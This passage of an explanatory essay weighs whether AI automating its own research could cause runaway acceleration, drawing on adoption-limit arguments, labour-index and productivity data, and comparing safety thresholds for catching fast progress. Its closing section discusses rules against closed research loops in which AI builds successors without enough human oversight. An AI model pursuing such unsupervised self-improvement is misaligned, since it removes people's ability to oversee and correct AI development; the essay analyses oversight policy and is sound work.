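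The loop could also make a small lead decisive. If one company automated its research two months before a rival, and its progress immediately became six times as fast, it would make a year's worth of progress at the old pace before the rival automated too. If both then moved at the new speed, the leader would still be only two months ahead, but those months would be worth 15 ECI points instead of 2.5. Without the speed-up, a company could turn a two-month lead into such an advantage only by outspending its rivals for years. Leaks would narrow the gap, since employees change jobs and rivals train on each other's outputs.

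Ordinary progress slows when companies can't get more chips, and governments can see the data centres, factories and power stations it involves. A software loop above the threshold keeps accelerating on chips a company already has, at least until experiments become the bottleneck. Export controls or limits on new data centres would then do much less to slow it.

These effects depend on a strong feedback loop. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, as METR's estimates for Anthropic imply, models gain about 13 points in the six months it takes to fix a fault, compared with seven or eight without the speedup. That is worse, but it leaves developers in a familiar situation, and slower growth in chips would still slow their progress.

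Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree more about the odds than about what to do. According to Patel, they agreed that in either case the prospect was extreme enough for society to need a plan, and that it didn't have one. Smith's argument fits this well. The feedback loop makes the most difference to how long people have to carry out the plan.

### Adoption as the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question how much capability growth matters, whatever its source. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they distinguish invention (better AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and adoption (people and firms deciding to use the products). Each has its own speed limits, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They also class electricity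 and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, restated the position but said the framework holds only as long as there is no discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but doubts that anything a company achieves in its laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work.

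In response to the essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's impact may begin gradually but argues that a slow start proves little about later effects and doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. A farm can take ten years to adopt a tractor because it also needs a driver, a mechanic and a bigger field. AI that could plan its own installation and train its own users would remove some of those delays, though legal and political ones would remain.

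The limits also apply least to AI companies, which adopt their own products within weeks. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel cites this as evidence that AI is already greatly speeding up AI progress. Narayanan, responding to Anthropic's chart, said that delegating a task is many steps away from automating the whole research process, which is itself many steps away from an intelligence explosion. Some software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and the benefits to their customers are unclear. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

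Harmful uses of AI don't require wide adoption, because one capable group is enough to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect modest average effects on jobs and output, but not to expect modest risks.

#### Research or ordinary work?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett gave a different reason to care less about automated research. American labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and another 0.2 to public research, together roughly 20% of the total. About half came from giving workers more machinery, buildings and other capital. American firms also spend about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour, so AI that can do all kinds of work would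 produce most of its value outside research.

They also argued that automating a researcher's job is harder than it looks. An occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They therefore expected AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully replace researchers, causing widespread and obvious disruption well before any explosion of science.

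Their arithmetic measures past growth, when research depended on scarce human researchers. It does not show how much growth research would produce if researchers became a million times as plentiful. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation implies a lot of growth in that case, and Trammell's version implies much less. So far, AI has also not advanced in the order that Erdil and Barnett predicted. It has made far more visible progress in mathematics and AI research than in replacing shop workers or estate agents. Their point about laboratory work still stands, because mathematics and AI research need little physical labour.

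In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that well-specified programming is a tiny part of the economy, but argues that AI research is an exception because progress in it is easy to measure, for example by the loss on text a model has not seen. Advances made on narrow problems have also proved useful more widely. The Transformer was designed for translation, and reasoning training began with school mathematics and simple programming. If that continues, AI that is good only at AI research could soon produce AI that is good at many other things. People who doubt this have to explain why the next general method would be harder to find by measuring progress than the last two were.

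### What the measured effects show

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on paid freelance projects, such as design, animation and data analysis. Evaluators decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The log-odds of success rose by 3.3 in those 13 months, nearly as fast as on FrontierMath in 2025. Fast progress on problems with checkable answers has therefore extended to at least some paid work that people have to judge.

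Epoch AI's trials on its own work are less encouraging. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for tasks such as graphic design and planning research. No model in Hong's tests met the employee standard. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, which was still below that standard.

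The two results are compatible. A freelance project usually comes with a clear brief and all the files, while an employee has to find out what colleagues want and notice what is missing. The pass marks also differ because Epoch AI compares models with its own staff. An average of 82% can also be worth much less than 82% of an employee if someone has to find and fix the other 18%.

So far the overall economy shows little change. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is barely above the 1.9% average that Erdil and Barnett cite for 1988–2022. The official figures may be too low, because they miss most of the income that the chip company Nvidia generates in the United States. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the resulting error in GDP growth at about 0.3 percentage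 points. Even if the whole error were in the productivity figure, the corrected rate would be about 2.5%, far below Christiano's 19%.

The productivity figure supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction for the short term, but their opponents could have made the same prediction for 2026. Smith's claim concerns 2040. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect large effects only after AI matches human research effort. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to transform their own research before the rest of the economy changes. Erdil and Barnett expected obvious disruption of ordinary work before then, so slow productivity growth counts more against their view than the others if research automation keeps advancing.

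Comparing the freelance results with productivity growth is more informative than looking at either alone. If AI can do most of these projects by 2028 while productivity still grows by about 2% a year, adoption is the main limit, at least for this kind of work. If productivity rises soon after the scores do, capability was the limit, and faster capability growth would make the economic effects arrive sooner.

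### A threshold that depends on the cause

The disagreement affects companies' safety rules. Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress counts only acceleration attributable to AI. If the company's progress became equally fast because it bought more chips or its human researchers made a discovery, the threshold would not apply, even though the resulting models might be just as dangerous.

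A speed-up from compute alone would be hard to sustain. In the example where effective compute grows 15-fold a year, doubling the pace means 225-fold growth. If algorithms still contribute a factor of three, training compute has to grow 75-fold in a year, while the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold. A company could do this once by moving a large share of its chips to a single training run, but not for long. This is a good reason to treat AI's contribution separately, since an AI-driven speed-up may lead to further speed-ups and is therefore a better guide to what could happen next.

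A more realistic gap in a threshold that counts only AI's contribution is that it misses speedups from human discoveries. The industry's measured pace roughly doubled in 2024, almost certainly without AI doing much of the research. Such a threshold would have missed the whole change because there was no feedback loop, yet developers had only about half as long to prepare for each new level of capability.

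Small changes in the estimate of how much AI contributed to a speedup can also move a company across a threshold. Suppose the threshold is double the old pace and a company is now progressing 2.2 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it accounts for a pace of 1.96 times the old one, and the company is below the threshold. At 85%, the figure is 2.02 and the company is above it. METR's own figure of 80% for Anthropic was a guess, so a company would have considerable freedom to decide which side of the threshold it was on.

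A capability threshold avoids this problem. It might require stronger safeguards once a model can find serious flaws in widely used software or carry out a month of research unaided. It would apply whether the ability came from chips, human ideas or AI research, and outsiders could test for it. But testing a single model doesn't show how soon the next one will arrive. Two companies could reach the same level at the same time while one is progressing six times as fast, and the faster one would need its next set of safeguards much sooner.

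Capability tests also don't measure changes in efficiency. A company that learned to run ten times as many copies of its best model could do much more research with no change in any capability score. Tadepalli separates better AI, which can do a larger share of research tasks, from more efficient AI, which produces more research from the same chips on tasks it can already do. In Tadepalli's model, self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

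Narayanan proposes regulating the process instead. A fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people involved at enough points to oversee it, would be easier to regulate than compute, superintelligence or harm. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that such autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely. The table compares how the three kinds of rule would treat four possible events.

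| Event | Speed-up caused by AI | Capability threshold | Rule on closed research loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human discovery doubles the pace, as in 2024 | Misses it | Catches dangerous models, but not the pace | Misses it |
| AI assistance doubles the pace while people direct the research | Catches it, if AI's share is measurable | Catches dangerous models, but not the pace | Misses it |
| AI does all the research, with little gain in speed | Misses it | Catches only dangerous models | Catches it |
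| A company runs ten times as many copies of the same model | Catches it only if research speeds up | Misses it | Misses it |

A capability threshold is the best guide to which safeguards a model needs now, since a dangerous ability is equally dangerous whatever produced it. The pace of progress from all causes is the better guide to how often a company should repeat its tests. At 15 ECI points a year, a company that tests every three months would see a gain of about four points between tests. At six times that pace, it would have to test every two weeks to keep the gain that small.
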